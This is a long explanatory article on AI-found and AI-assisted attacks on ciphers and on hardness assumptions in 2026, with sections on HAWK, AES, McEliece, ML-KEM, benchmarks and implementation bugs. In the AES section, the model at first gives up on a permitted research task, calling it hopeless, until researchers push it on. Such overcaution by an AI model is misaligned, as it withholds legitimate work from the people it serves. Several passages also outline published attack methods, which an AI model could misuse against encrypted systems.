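Human researchers had been working on the same problem. In June, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) described an attack that would run in polynomial time if four unproven assumptions held. Saarinen tried to build it with two language models, using perhaps a few hundred prompts over two days. In the smallest test, the critical step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts. When he doubled the dimension, it failed in all 51 attempts, and a quantity that had to stay small for the attack to work rose from 242 to 87,330. One of the four assumptions was wrong. Cong Ling, who co-wrote the paper,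 said afterwards that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". AI had helped to refute his group's attack and had found a working one first.

### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's second attack targets a version of AES-128 that runs only seven of the cipher's ten rounds. It speeds up the 2013 attack that takes about 2^99 steps.

In that attack, the attacker chooses 256 messages that differ in only one byte and lists the value of one particular byte of each result after four rounds. There are 2^2048 conceivable lists, but four rounds of AES can produce only a tiny fraction of them, and the attacker stores the relevant ones in a table beforehand. The cipher has other rounds before and after these four. The attacker guesses just enough bytes of the key to undo them, calculates the list and looks it up. If the table contains the list, the guess is probably right.

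Every guessed byte multiplies the number of lookups by 256. In 2010 Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir noticed that one of the bytes only changes the order of the values in the list, so they stored the values without their order and no longer had to guess that byte. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, describe how Mythos Preview removed another guess.

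This second byte changes the values themselves, but in a regular way. The lookup table in AES replaces each byte with its reciprocal in a number system of 256 elements and then applies a simple linear step. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) explains that if the attacker takes reciprocals of the stored values, the unknown byte only multiplies them all by one number and adds another. Some quantities stay the same under such a change. For example, in the ordinary numbers 1, 3 and 7, the gap between the first and last is three times the gap between the first two. Doubling each number and adding 5 gives 7, 11 and 19, where the ratio is still three. Mythos Preview used the same principle to make a fingerprint of the whole list that is the same for all 256 values of the byte, so one lookup replaces 256.

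At first, computing the fingerprint took so long that it cancelled the saving. Further optimisations reduced the total to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 steps, depending on the counting method, making the attack about 200 to 800 times faster than before.

The attacker still has to get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 chosen blocks, which would take about 20 trillion years at a terabyte a second. This method also doesn't work against the full cipher, because undoing another round at either end would mean guessing all 16 bytes of a round key, which takes as much work as trying every AES-128 key.

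Researchers had to push the model to attempt the problem. Early runs ended with messages that AES was "the most-studied block cipher in existence" and had nothing easy left to find. A researcher replied that models tend to assume the task is impossible and need a lot of prompting, and the model then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. It received only three more substantive prompts over the next three days, telling it to stop looking for simple attacks, to keep the same target and to find something worth publishing. The idea for the fingerprint came at the end of those three days. The whole project took about a week of the model's time and a billion tokens (roughly, word fragments) of output, and cost another $100,000.

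Checking the attack took longer. Two researchers, neither a cryptographer by training, needed nearly a month to become confident in the result. Nobody can run an attack of 2^89 steps, so Nasr and Carlini ran it on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key. On real seven-round AES, they supplied the right table entry and the rare message pair that an attacker would have to find, and then recovered all 50 test keys. They also had a computer check a proof of the formula behind the fingerprint.

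Academic cryptographers had a closely related idea at about the same time. Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, use the same reciprocal step to reduce the time and memory of the same 2013 attack. The archive received their paper the day after Anthropic's announcement, but it also contains two other techniques, so they had probably been working on it for some time. They call it surprising that nobody had examined this use of the reciprocal before.

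### LEA and Serpent

The gains were larger on two ciphers that researchers have studied less than AES. LEA, an internationally standardised cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best previous attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 units of work. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a 13-round attack that needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. The researchers trust this attack more than the AES one because they could test it by choosing a random key and recovering it. However, some keys are harder to recover than others.

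For Serpent, which finished second to AES in NIST's competition, the model found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds. The published attack on six rounds needed more than 2^70 pairs of messages and 2^90 decryptions. The full versions of LEA and Serpent have 11 and 26 more rounds than the model could break. The model improved attacks on the Salsa20 cipher and the hash functions SHA-1 and Poseidon by less than a factor of ten. Anthropic had not published the details of any of these attacks when it announced them.

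### CryptanalysisBench

Announcements of successful attacks don't show how often a model fails. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 191 tasks, most of them ciphers, hash functions and signature schemes submitted to four NIST competitions. Three of the eight authors work at Anthropic, which makes three of the models tested.

In each task, the model reads the scheme's source code and has two hours to write an attack program. A separate program holds the secret key and responds only to queries that a real attacker could make. The attack must then succeed against new keys. If the task has only two possible answers, such as which of two messages a ciphertext contains, the attack must be right in at least 17 of 20 trials, which guessing would achieve about once in a thousand attempts.

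People had already found practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. The authors knew of no attack on the other 142 that was practical enough to put them in that group, and made three weakened versions of most of these 142. Each model had two attempts at each task.

| Model | Schemes broken out of the 49 with known attacks | Success rate on the others at full strength | Schemes broken out of the other 142, in any version |
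|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 4.4% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 5.9% | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 6.7% | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 7.4% | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 8.9% | 61 |

Anyone can download GLM-5.2, the weakest of the five, and run it without the developer's permission.

Between them, the models broke 14 of these schemes at full strength, but only two of the attacks, those on SpoC and KINDI, exploited flaws in the design itself. Ten others exploited programming errors in the sample code, and the remaining two exploited gaps in the written specification.

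The cipher SpoC encrypts data and protects it against alteration. One version skips its first scrambling step when the message and its accompanying data are both empty. An attacker who requests the encryption of one empty message and one short message can learn the cipher's entire internal state, then run the cipher backwards from that state to get the 128-bit key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 separately found this attack, using the same two requests, and apparently nobody had published it before.

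KINDI's designers left out a common safeguard, in which the receiver encrypts the decrypted message again and checks that the result matches the ciphertext it received. They had published a proof that the check was unnecessary because only one ciphertext could lead to any given shared key. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered ciphertexts can lead to the same key. An attacker can send many altered ciphertexts and work out the private key from which ones the receiver accepts.

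When the models failed on schemes with known attacks, they had usually identified the weakness but had not written a working program to exploit it. With 16 hours instead of two, Mythos 5 broke 47 of these 49 schemes. It carried out the Castryck–Decru attack on SIKE in 8.9 hours. Across the 142 other schemes, its successes rose from 61 to 75, but most of the additional full-strength successes came from exploiting programming errors.

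A model that breaks a cipher may be remembering a published attack. To test for this, the researchers used AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, because the best attack on its core function appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The attacker sees the results of using one secret with many public values, and the problem gets harder as the number of values falls. The published attack, by human specialists, works with 11 values. Mythos 5 and an older model, Opus 4.7, succeeded with 25, using a simpler trick that is not in the published paper, but no model succeeded with 15. The models could therefore find an attack they had not read, but it was weaker than the specialists'.

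### The McEliece cryptosystem

Robert McEliece's public-key cipher, proposed in 1978, is the oldest that cryptographers still expect to resist quantum computers. The recipient publishes a disguised error-correcting code. The sender encodes a message with it and adds deliberate errors, which only someone who knows the code's hidden structure can remove efficiently. The international standards body ISO adopted a modern version, Classic McEliece, in June 2026.

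*Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, August 2026) gives a much faster way to tell a McEliece public key from a random table of bits. The key's columns behave like points on a hidden curve. The method sets one column aside, finds equations that all the others satisfy, and checks whether the remaining column satisfies them too. As a simpler example, five points in a plane usually determine an ellipse or similar curve. A sixth point chosen at random would almost never lie on that curve, so if the sixth point does, all six probably came from it.

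The new method distinguishes Classic McEliece keys from random data but does not decrypt messages. The cipher's designers never claimed that its keys look random. But Ivezic (2026), in *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding*, notes that they had dismissed earlier methods of this type partly because those took more computation than decrypting a message by the best general method. The new one would take an estimated 2^114 to 2^124 operations, compared with 2^151 to 2^287 for decryption, and at least 13 exabytes of memory. Ghoshal and colleagues sketch a way to extend it to decryption, but they could not test the complete attack on the type of code that Classic McEliece uses.

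AI had a supporting role in this work. Ivezic, citing the paper's disclosure, reports that the main results came from human trial and error during a failed attempt to build a private database search. OpenAI's Codex then checked the results, made the attack more efficient, drafted some of the proofs and programmed the experiments. He expects the most disputed part of the paper to be its cost estimates, which are also the part the authors credit most directly to AI.

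*HOVER* (Saarinen, 2026) presents a way to recover private keys for some McEliece codes. Saarinen says that a language model discovered the main shortcut. He used the method to solve five public challenges. A 12-core laptop took a little over six minutes to solve one labeled 252, so named because trying every possibility would take about 2^252 steps. The challenges used codes that suit the attack, and he does not think it threatens Classic McEliece in its present form.

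The most serious claim is in Vedenev's *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes* (2026), whose abstract does not mention AI. Vedenev turns the August method into an attack that recovers the private key, and has used it to solve two previously unsolved challenges. Apon (2026), in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack*, objected that the first version would need more than 2^1500 operations against the largest Classic McEliece keys. Vedenev has since revised the attack and says that the objection no longer applies. In the November 2026 revision, he estimates that the attack would need 2^90 to 2^101 bit operations against Classic McEliece. Saarinen (2026), in *Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece*, estimates that a related attack would need 2^127 to 2^145. Both estimates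 are below the security levels that the designers claimed.

Both estimates depend on unproven assumptions and leave out the work of moving data in and out of memory, which could be the largest part of the attack. But 2^90 is too low to be safe in itself, since the bitcoin network computes that many hashes in about two weeks. If Vedenev's assumptions hold at full size, a standardised cipher has lost most of its security margin within months. At least one service, the VPN provider Mullvad, would have some protection because it combines Classic McEliece with a lattice scheme, so an attacker would have to break both.

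### From candidate ciphers to ciphers in use

The cryptographer Matthew Green sees Anthropic's results as known methods combined in a new way. The evidence on HAWK supports him. Van Gent and Pulles had explained what a hidden symmetry would do, Ducas had supplied the method for grid-like lattices, and Saarinen says most of the ingredients were well known to the HAWK team. In their paper, Straznickas and Weis thank the team for helping them credit earlier work, a task they say AI makes harder. But Green's description gives users of encryption little comfort, because the attack that broke SIKE also combined published results.

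Anthropic expects models to keep improving and to find weaknesses in ciphers that have received too little scrutiny. It sells the models, so it benefits if people believe this, but the benchmark offers some support. Of the 49 schemes with known attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine, and Mythos 5, released less than a year later, broke 42. This is evidence of rapid progress towards what human experts can already do, but weaker evidence about how far models will go beyond them, because attacks on these schemes were already known.

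Candidates were also broken in NIST's first post-quantum competition, but the attack on HAWK was new in how little money, time and expertise it took. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review before a non-specialist with a $100,000 budget removed 42 bits of security from its main version in less than three days of work. For young ciphers with a lot of algebraic structure, years of unsuccessful human attacks are therefore less reassuring than they used to be.

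The evidence on AES suggests the opposite. On a similar budget, Mythos Preview sped up an already impractical attack by a factor of less than 2^10 and did not extend it to more rounds. Success against versions with fewer rounds also reveals little about the full ten-round cipher, because each added round makes an attack much harder. The best known attacks take about 2^16 steps for five rounds, 2^40 for six and, even after that improvement, about 2^90 for seven. Still, $100,000 is a small sum for an intelligence agency, and one week of work by one model is a weak test of what a superintelligent attacker could find.

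Anthropic predicts that models will produce results faster than people can check them. The AES attack, for example, took a week to find and a month to check. Slow checking would delay the designers and standards bodies that decide which ciphers to trust, but it would hardly delay an attacker. The attacks that take months to check mostly need too much computation to run. Someone with a practical attack can try it on recorded traffic and see whether readable text comes out.

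## AI results on the mathematical problems beneath encryption

The attack on HAWK exploits a symmetry in the scheme's own keys, and the designers could respond by withdrawing it. In October and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced theorems about whole classes of mathematical problems. An algorithm that quickly solves every problem in a class threatens every cipher that relies on that class, including ciphers nobody has designed yet.

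However, such a theorem usually describes only how the work grows with the size of the problem. It leaves out constant factors, which can make the new algorithm slower than exhaustive search at every practical size. For HAWK-512, Straznickas and Weis estimated that the work at the actual key size would take about 2^108 gates. When a theorem covers a whole class, someone still has to calculate that figure separately for each cipher.

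### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the version of satisfiability in which each condition involves at most three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying all 2^*n* ways to set *n* variables takes about 2^*n* steps. Better algorithms had reduced this to about 1.31^*n*. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that, for some constant *c* above zero, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem in 2^(*cn*) steps. Under this hypothesis, better algorithms might lower the base from 1.31 to 1.1, say, but could not bring it arbitrarily close to 1. Researchers used the hypothesis in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems have no fast algorithm.

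On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic released its own refutation within two days. Both algorithms count the solutions of a 3-SAT problem in about

2^(*C* · *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*))

steps, where *C* is a constant. The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the cost eventually falls below 2^(*cn*) for every positive *c*. But it shrinks very slowly. With *C* set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 1 at 65,536 variables, three quarters at 2^64 variables, and one half at 2^256.

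*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's method works. The method turns the problem into a set of tables, each pair of which shares some bits. In a simple case, each table covers some of the conditions and contains a 1 for every setting of its bits that satisfies them and a 0 for every other setting. For any setting of all the bits, the product of the matching entries is 1 if every condition holds and 0 otherwise, so adding up these products over all settings counts the solutions.

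To avoid adding them one at a time, which would be exhaustive search, the algorithm gives each table its own copy of the shared bits and includes tests that the copies agree. It rewrites the tests as a sum of simpler terms, some with minus signs, and calculates each term in whatever order takes the least computation. It then merges groups of tables and repeats the procedure. Each repetition multiplies the exponent by about 0.71, or 1/√2, but squares the number of tables needed. Ten repetitions, starting from two tables, would make the exponent 32 times smaller and require 2^1,024 tables. The √(log *n*) in the formula comes from this trade-off.

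Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's published algorithm would overtake the best earlier methods for general 3-SAT only above 2^(2.2 trillion) variables. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. His own improvements reduce the threshold to 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's main algorithm is an exhaustive search below 2^(10 billion) variables, and that the same is true of an alternative version below 2^131,071.

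Small improvements are unlikely to make these figures practical. Majdoddin argues that no algorithm built the same way as Anthropic's could help with general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables. He wrote his preprint with Anthropic's Claude models, but others independently calculated some of the thresholds and got matching values.

### Checking the refutation

According to Enter.co, OpenAI says that its model found the proof on 16 October and that the company checked it with the proof language Lean the next day. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker result, with (log log *n*)² where the paper has log log *n*, but this is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

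Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions and earlier steps, so it would accept a correct proof about the wrong problem. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that people still have to check that the definitions describe the intended problem. Szeider examined the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, but he did not judge the proof itself.

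Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to lead an independent review. They wrote that their participation was not a certification and asked OpenAI for all the raw data, which the company agreed to publish. On 3 December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described both refutations as claims.

Many specialists already accept the result. Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was dead. By then, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler versions of the proof, which would have been hard to do without understanding the argument. The hypothesis is very probably false, since two companies' algorithms, a Lean check and these simpler proofs all support the refutation.

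Among experts on the assumption, Williams had doubted it for years and felt vindicated, while Paturi was surprised, according to The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. Impagliazzo would have preferred the discovery to come from a person who could explain how they thought of it.

### Why subexponential is not polynomial

The security of AES, RSA and the lattice schemes never relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned the hardest 3-SAT problems, whereas a cipher's security depends on randomly chosen keys being hard to find. Refuting it also does not show that P equals NP, because the new algorithms are subexponential rather than polynomial. An algorithm is subexponential if its running time eventually falls below 2^(*cn*) for every positive *c*. This covers a huge range of running times, including quasi-polynomial ones, which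 grow roughly like *n*^(log *n*).

The table compares these kinds of growth with every hidden constant set to 1.

| Cost | *n* = 256 | *n* = 65,536 | *n* = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n*³ (polynomial) | 2^24 | 2^48 | 2^60 |
| *n*^(log *n*) (quasi-polynomial) | 2^64 | 2^256 | 2^400 |
| 2^(√*n*) (subexponential) | 2^16 | 2^256 | 2^1,024 |
| The formula for the new 3-SAT algorithms | 2^272 | 2^65,536 | 2^1,013,000 |
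| 2^*n* (exponential) | 2^256 | 2^65,536 | 2^1,048,576 |

At *n* = 256, the new 3-SAT formula gives more steps than trying every possibility, and the 2^(√*n*) algorithm takes fewer steps than the polynomial one. The growth rates fall into their expected order only at larger sizes, so we can learn little about the security of a fixed-length key from whether an attack is classed as polynomial or exponential. The number field sieve, a subexponential attack on RSA, has been known for over thirty years, but people still use RSA with longer keys.

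The 3-SAT algorithms also do not carry over easily to other problems. Fortnow notes that they give nothing new for the knapsack problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating AES adds too many as well. A circuit for AES-128 has roughly 30,000 gates, and the usual translation needs a variable for almost every gate. To beat trying all 2^128 keys, a 3-SAT algorithm would have to run in fewer than about 2^(0.004*n) steps, where n is the number of variables.

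Theorists can fall back on an older conjecture, made by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt in 1990, that the exponent cannot shrink to a fixed lower power of the problem's length, such as *n*^0.99. The new algorithms do not contradict it. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) prove that slightly weaker versions of many conclusions drawn from the Exponential Time Hypothesis still follow from the older conjecture. They also list further fallbacks in case that conjecture fails too.

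The refutation has nevertheless led to new attacks on lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of independent researchers, mentions in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that people have used OpenAI's result to design attacks on structured lattices that take slightly subexponential time on ordinary computers, whereas the standard attacks take exponential time. If the new attacks rely on the 3-SAT algorithm directly, they probably become faster than the standard ones only at similarly absurd sizes.

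### The dihedral coset problem

Lattice schemes are supposed to resist quantum computers, but a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem is one of the main ways they could fail. Regev showed in 2004 that such an algorithm would also solve certain lattice problems, and later researchers closely connected the dihedral coset problem to Learning With Errors.

The problem is to find a secret number *s* between 0 and *N* − 1. The solver receives many quantum states, each of which combines two pairs, (0, *x*) and (1, *x* + *s*), with equal weight. The number *x* is random, and *x* + *s* wraps around after *N* − 1. Subtracting *x* from *x* + *s* would give *s*, but measuring a state returns only one of its pairs, and the next state has a different *x*.

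Regev's approach converts each state into a single qubit that holds a little information about *s*, tied to a known random number. The computer then combines many qubits by adding up every possible selection of their known numbers at once. To recover *s*, it must erase the record of which selection gave which total. That requires finding the selection from its total, which is a version of the knapsack problem that Merkle and Hellman used for their cipher.

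In July 2026, Simon, of Amazon Web Services, claimed in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) to have found a way to erase the record without solving a knapsack problem. Simon said the method gave polynomial-time quantum algorithms for approximating shortest lattice vectors and for Learning With Errors. It would have affected both unstructured and structured lattices. The claim did not last, and the blogger fprox added "update: No!" to the title of *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* By October, the survey *Beyond LWE* (2026) was treating a break of the problem as something that had not happened.

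Chen had made a similar claim in April 2024 by a different route, but other researchers found an error in it within days. The survey also describes a proposed repair, whose current version reaches its conclusion about Learning With Errors only under extra assumptions. Apon published a rebuttal of two versions of the repair in October 2025. *Cyclotomic Cosets* (2026) makes a more modest claim, which has held up better. It gives a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for a close relative of Learning With Errors, but the algorithm needs more quantum samples than anyone can produce from a Learning With Errors problem.

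### Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that its unreleased Claude models had found. The most prominent result is a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for problems on module lattices, the structured lattices used in two standards that NIST issued in 2024, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signing data. Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that most browsers and web servers already support ML-KEM, and that Signal and Apple's iMessage use it too.

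Like HAWK, ML-KEM stores its numbers as the coefficients of polynomials and treats *x*ⁿ as −1. Its secret consists of *k* polynomials with *n* coefficients each. The most practical known attacks ignore this arrangement and treat the lattice like any other. Anthropic's algorithm exploits it, and CIRG gives the running time as

*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*)

where poly(*k*) stands for some polynomial in *k*. If *k* stays fixed while *n* grows, this is far slower growth than the exponential cost of earlier attacks. But the standards do the opposite and keep *n* at 256. The three sizes of ML-KEM use 2, 3 and 4 polynomials, so designers get more strength by increasing *k*, and the theorem's large speedup never takes effect.

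The number of operations the attack needs depends heavily on the part of the exponent that the theorem leaves open. Suppose that for a given *k* the attack takes *n*^(*c* · log₂ *n*) operations. If *n* is 256, or 2^8, then log₂ *n* is 8 and the attack takes 2^(8 × 8*c*), or 2^(64*c*), operations.

| *c* | Cost at *n* = 256 | Cost at *n* = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^64 | 2^81 |
| 2 | 2^128 | 2^162 |
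| 16 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,296 |

All three rows satisfy the same theorem. With *c* = 1, a large quantum computer would seriously endanger ML-KEM, and with *c* = 16 nobody could ever run the attack.

CIRG estimates that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, under assumptions that favour the attacker. In the illustration, that puts *c* well above 15.6. The group used AI models to optimise the attack before estimating how many operations it would need. Anthropic says it also tried to extend the attack to widely used schemes and could not.

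CIRG expects people to improve the attack soon, and says the key question is whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the actual standards. They need not. Within four days of Anthropic's 3-SAT paper, Majdoddin had reduced its threshold from 2^(2.2 trillion) to 2^(8.6 billion) variables, a huge improvement with no practical value. However, cutting *c* from 16 to 2 would bring the attack down to 2^128, even though it would barely change a theorem about growth. A superintelligent attacker could search for that kind of reduction and build hardware only after finding one.

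Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also published Lean versions of the main claims. These can support the theorem, but an attack on the standards would depend on details such as the size of the deliberate errors and the number of polynomials. Anthropic's researchers ran their attack on HAWK-256, but nobody can run this algorithm to settle the matter. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes Ryan as saying that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they are meant for do not exist yet.

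### Evidence for unstructured lattices

CIRG says that Anthropic's other three papers strengthen the theory behind encryption based on unstructured lattices. Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on unstructured schemes, and no better attack using ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, structured or unstructured.

CIRG regards this as "meaningful evidence" for the unstructured schemes. The same models found a new way to exploit structure, so their failure elsewhere is more informative than a weak system's would be. But outsiders cannot judge the search without knowing how much effort went into it. CIRG has therefore asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much work they put into each.

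Schemes built on unstructured lattices need larger keys than those built on structured ones. The smallest version of FrodoKEM, the best-known unstructured scheme, has a public key of 9,616 bytes, while the smallest ML-KEM public key is 800 bytes. The larger keys are acceptable for many connections but awkward for small devices.

Signatures can be built from hash functions alone, without lattices. Ethereum researcher Justin Drake said Anthropic's release vindicated plans to rely only on hashes for Bitcoin and Ethereum, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin was more worried about systems that calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. He said researchers "desperately need" other mathematical foundations for those systems.

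### The release of the lattice papers

Anthropic shared the results with several members of CIRG on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and also gave drafts to the American government. This let CIRG publish its assessment on the same day as the papers. Some information came out before publication. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on the Friday before that a major theoretical breakthrough was coming but would not endanger systems in use. On Sunday the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis posted a link to CIRG's new website, and people began to guess that AI had broken encryption. He then said that the group was independent and that his post was not an announcement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

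Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, disclosed that the result did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum, to calm cryptocurrency owners. After publication he asked why Anthropic had left that job to "random folks like me" and allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". Mert Mumtaz, who runs an infrastructure company for the Solana cryptocurrency, called the release a nothingburger.

Kobeissi's criticism is fair, since one public sentence from Anthropic on Sunday would have prevented much of the alarm. Mumtaz is right about the encryption people use today, but the finding matters for choosing ciphers that have to last decades. Anthropic said it now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, though it still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available.

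### Moving to new ciphers

Ryan advises organisations that already use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to replace it is a greater risk than the new algorithm. He wrote that NIST had made no statement as of 1 December. According to Chowdhary's *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (2026), by 3 December Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies had joined the NSA in urging a fast move to post-quantum encryption.

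These positions mostly apply to different organisations. Those that have moved to ML-KEM can wait, while those that still rely on RSA or elliptic curves have a more urgent problem. Breaking an elliptic-curve key with Shor's algorithm would take about 2^26 of the most resource-intensive quantum gates, while Anthropic's attack on ML-KEM would take well over 2^1,000 operations. CIRG also warns that delay would prolong the use of the weaker systems.

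In the United States, NIST had already proposed, in a draft plan from November 2024, to discourage RSA-2048 after 2030 and to disallow RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2035. The NSA had ruled that new equipment for national-security systems must support post-quantum ciphers from January 2027. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre asked organisations to finish their most important replacements by 2031 and the rest by 2035.

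CIRG also recommends the highest security level that each application can support. For ML-KEM, that means using four polynomials instead of two, which increases the computation needed for both the old attacks and the new one. If *c* grew with the square of *k*, for example, the change would multiply the new attack's exponent by four. The user would need only some extra data and computing time. The change would not help against an attack whose running time barely depended on *k*.

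### Hybrid encryption

A hybrid protects one connection with two different schemes. In the usual version for websites, the browser and the server agree on one secret with elliptic curves and another with ML-KEM. They then feed both into a hash function to make the key that encrypts the traffic. An attacker who learns only one of the secrets still cannot calculate the key. The elliptic-curve part adds only 32 bytes in each direction to the more than 1,000 that ML-KEM needs.

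This combination protects well against an unexpected lattice attack that runs on an ordinary computer, or against a programming error in new ML-KEM software. It protects much less against a practical version of Anthropic's algorithm, because anyone able to run it could probably also break the elliptic-curve half. To resist quantum attacks, both halves need to be post-quantum schemes from different branches of mathematics. A lattice scheme and Classic McEliece would qualify, although recent work has reduced confidence in McEliece too.

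The benefit also depends on how likely the two schemes are to fail together. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being broken within thirty years. If the breaks are independent, the chance that both schemes are broken is 1%. But an attacker good enough at algebra to break one is more likely than most to break the other, so the actual chance is between 1% and 10%. And if the world is Impagliazzo's Minicrypt, where public-key encryption is impossible, a strong enough attacker could break any such pair.

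### Replaceable ciphers and recorded traffic

CIRG advises designers to make individual ciphers easy to replace. In web encryption, for example, the browser sends a list of the schemes it supports and the server picks one, so an update can add a new scheme without changing the rest of the system. Designers also eventually have to remove the old scheme, or an attacker who can interfere with the connection may be able to trick both sides into choosing it. Ciphers are much harder to replace when they are built into a device's chips, or when the device is a satellite or pacemaker that rarely receives updates.

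A quick replacement protects only messages sent afterwards. Someone who records encrypted traffic today can keep it until a new algorithm or machine makes it readable, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Using fresh keys for each visit does not prevent this, because the recording includes the exchange that produced those keys. Ryan says this threat is why ML-KEM has spread faster than the new signature schemes.

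The danger depends on how long the data has to stay secret. Suppose a hospital switches from RSA to a hybrid in 2032, and one of its files has to remain private for 40 years. An attacker who recorded the file in 2031 has until 2071 to build a quantum computer, wait for someone else to build one, or find a faster way to factor on an ordinary computer. Files sent after the switch are safer, but they stay private only if at least one half of the hybrid remains unbroken over the following decades. The hospital can re-encrypt its own copies with a better cipher, but it can't change the copy the attacker already has.

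## Faults in software and devices that encrypt

The attacks on HAWK and McEliece target the mathematics of those schemes. An implementation flaw is an error in the program or device that runs a cipher. It can expose keys or messages even if the cipher is sound, so an attacker who finds one may not have to solve a hard mathematical problem.

### Debian's short list of keys

Software that makes a key needs random numbers. It collects unpredictable data from the computer, mixes the data into a pool and calculates the key from the pool. In September 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, removed two lines from Debian's copy of OpenSSL, a library of encryption code that much of the internet uses. A testing tool had flagged the lines for reading memory that no program had filled, but one of them also mixed the unpredictable data into the pool. Without that line, the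 only input that varied between runs was the process number, which Linux gives to each running program and which had 32,768 possible values.

There were therefore about 2^15 possible keys for a given type of machine and key. A random 128-bit key has 2^113 (roughly 10^34) times as many possibilities. The security researcher HD Moore generated every possible key of two common types for ordinary PCs in about two hours, using 31 processor cores. The keys looked normal, and factoring one of the 2,048-bit RSA keys would have been as hard as ever, but anyone could look it up in the list instead.

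The altered code was public for 20 months before Luciano Bello, a Debian developer, noticed the problem in 2008. Installing the corrected software did not replace the weak keys already made. Scott Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers every day after the announcement and found weak keys on 751. Almost six months later, 30% of those servers still had them.

### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a bug in a part of OpenSSL that did no encryption. This part let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a little data, stating the length and asking for the data back. From 2012 to 2014, OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the actual length. If someone sent one byte and stated its length as 64 kilobytes, the server returned the byte along with whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords or the server's private key.

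Zakir Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular websites with encryption were vulnerable to the Heartbleed bug. Cloudflare at first doubted that attackers could use the bug to get private keys, so it set up a test server and invited people to try. Two of them got the key within a day, one after about 2.5 million requests and the other after about 100,000. Many sites did not yet use fresh keys for each visit, so someone who stole a site's private key could also have decrypted traffic recorded earlier. Only about 10% of the vulnerable sites replaced their certificates in the following month, and 14% of those kept the same private key.

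Errors of this type still turn up. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* describes one from April 2026 in which a program that tries to encrypt with an invalid RSA public key can send leftover memory to the other side. It affected fewer programs than Heartbleed, because a program that checks the public key first is safe.

### Timing, power and radio

A device can also leak its key while running correct code, because every calculation takes time, uses power and emits faint radio waves. Cryptographers call these leaks side channels. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that timing alone can reveal a private key.

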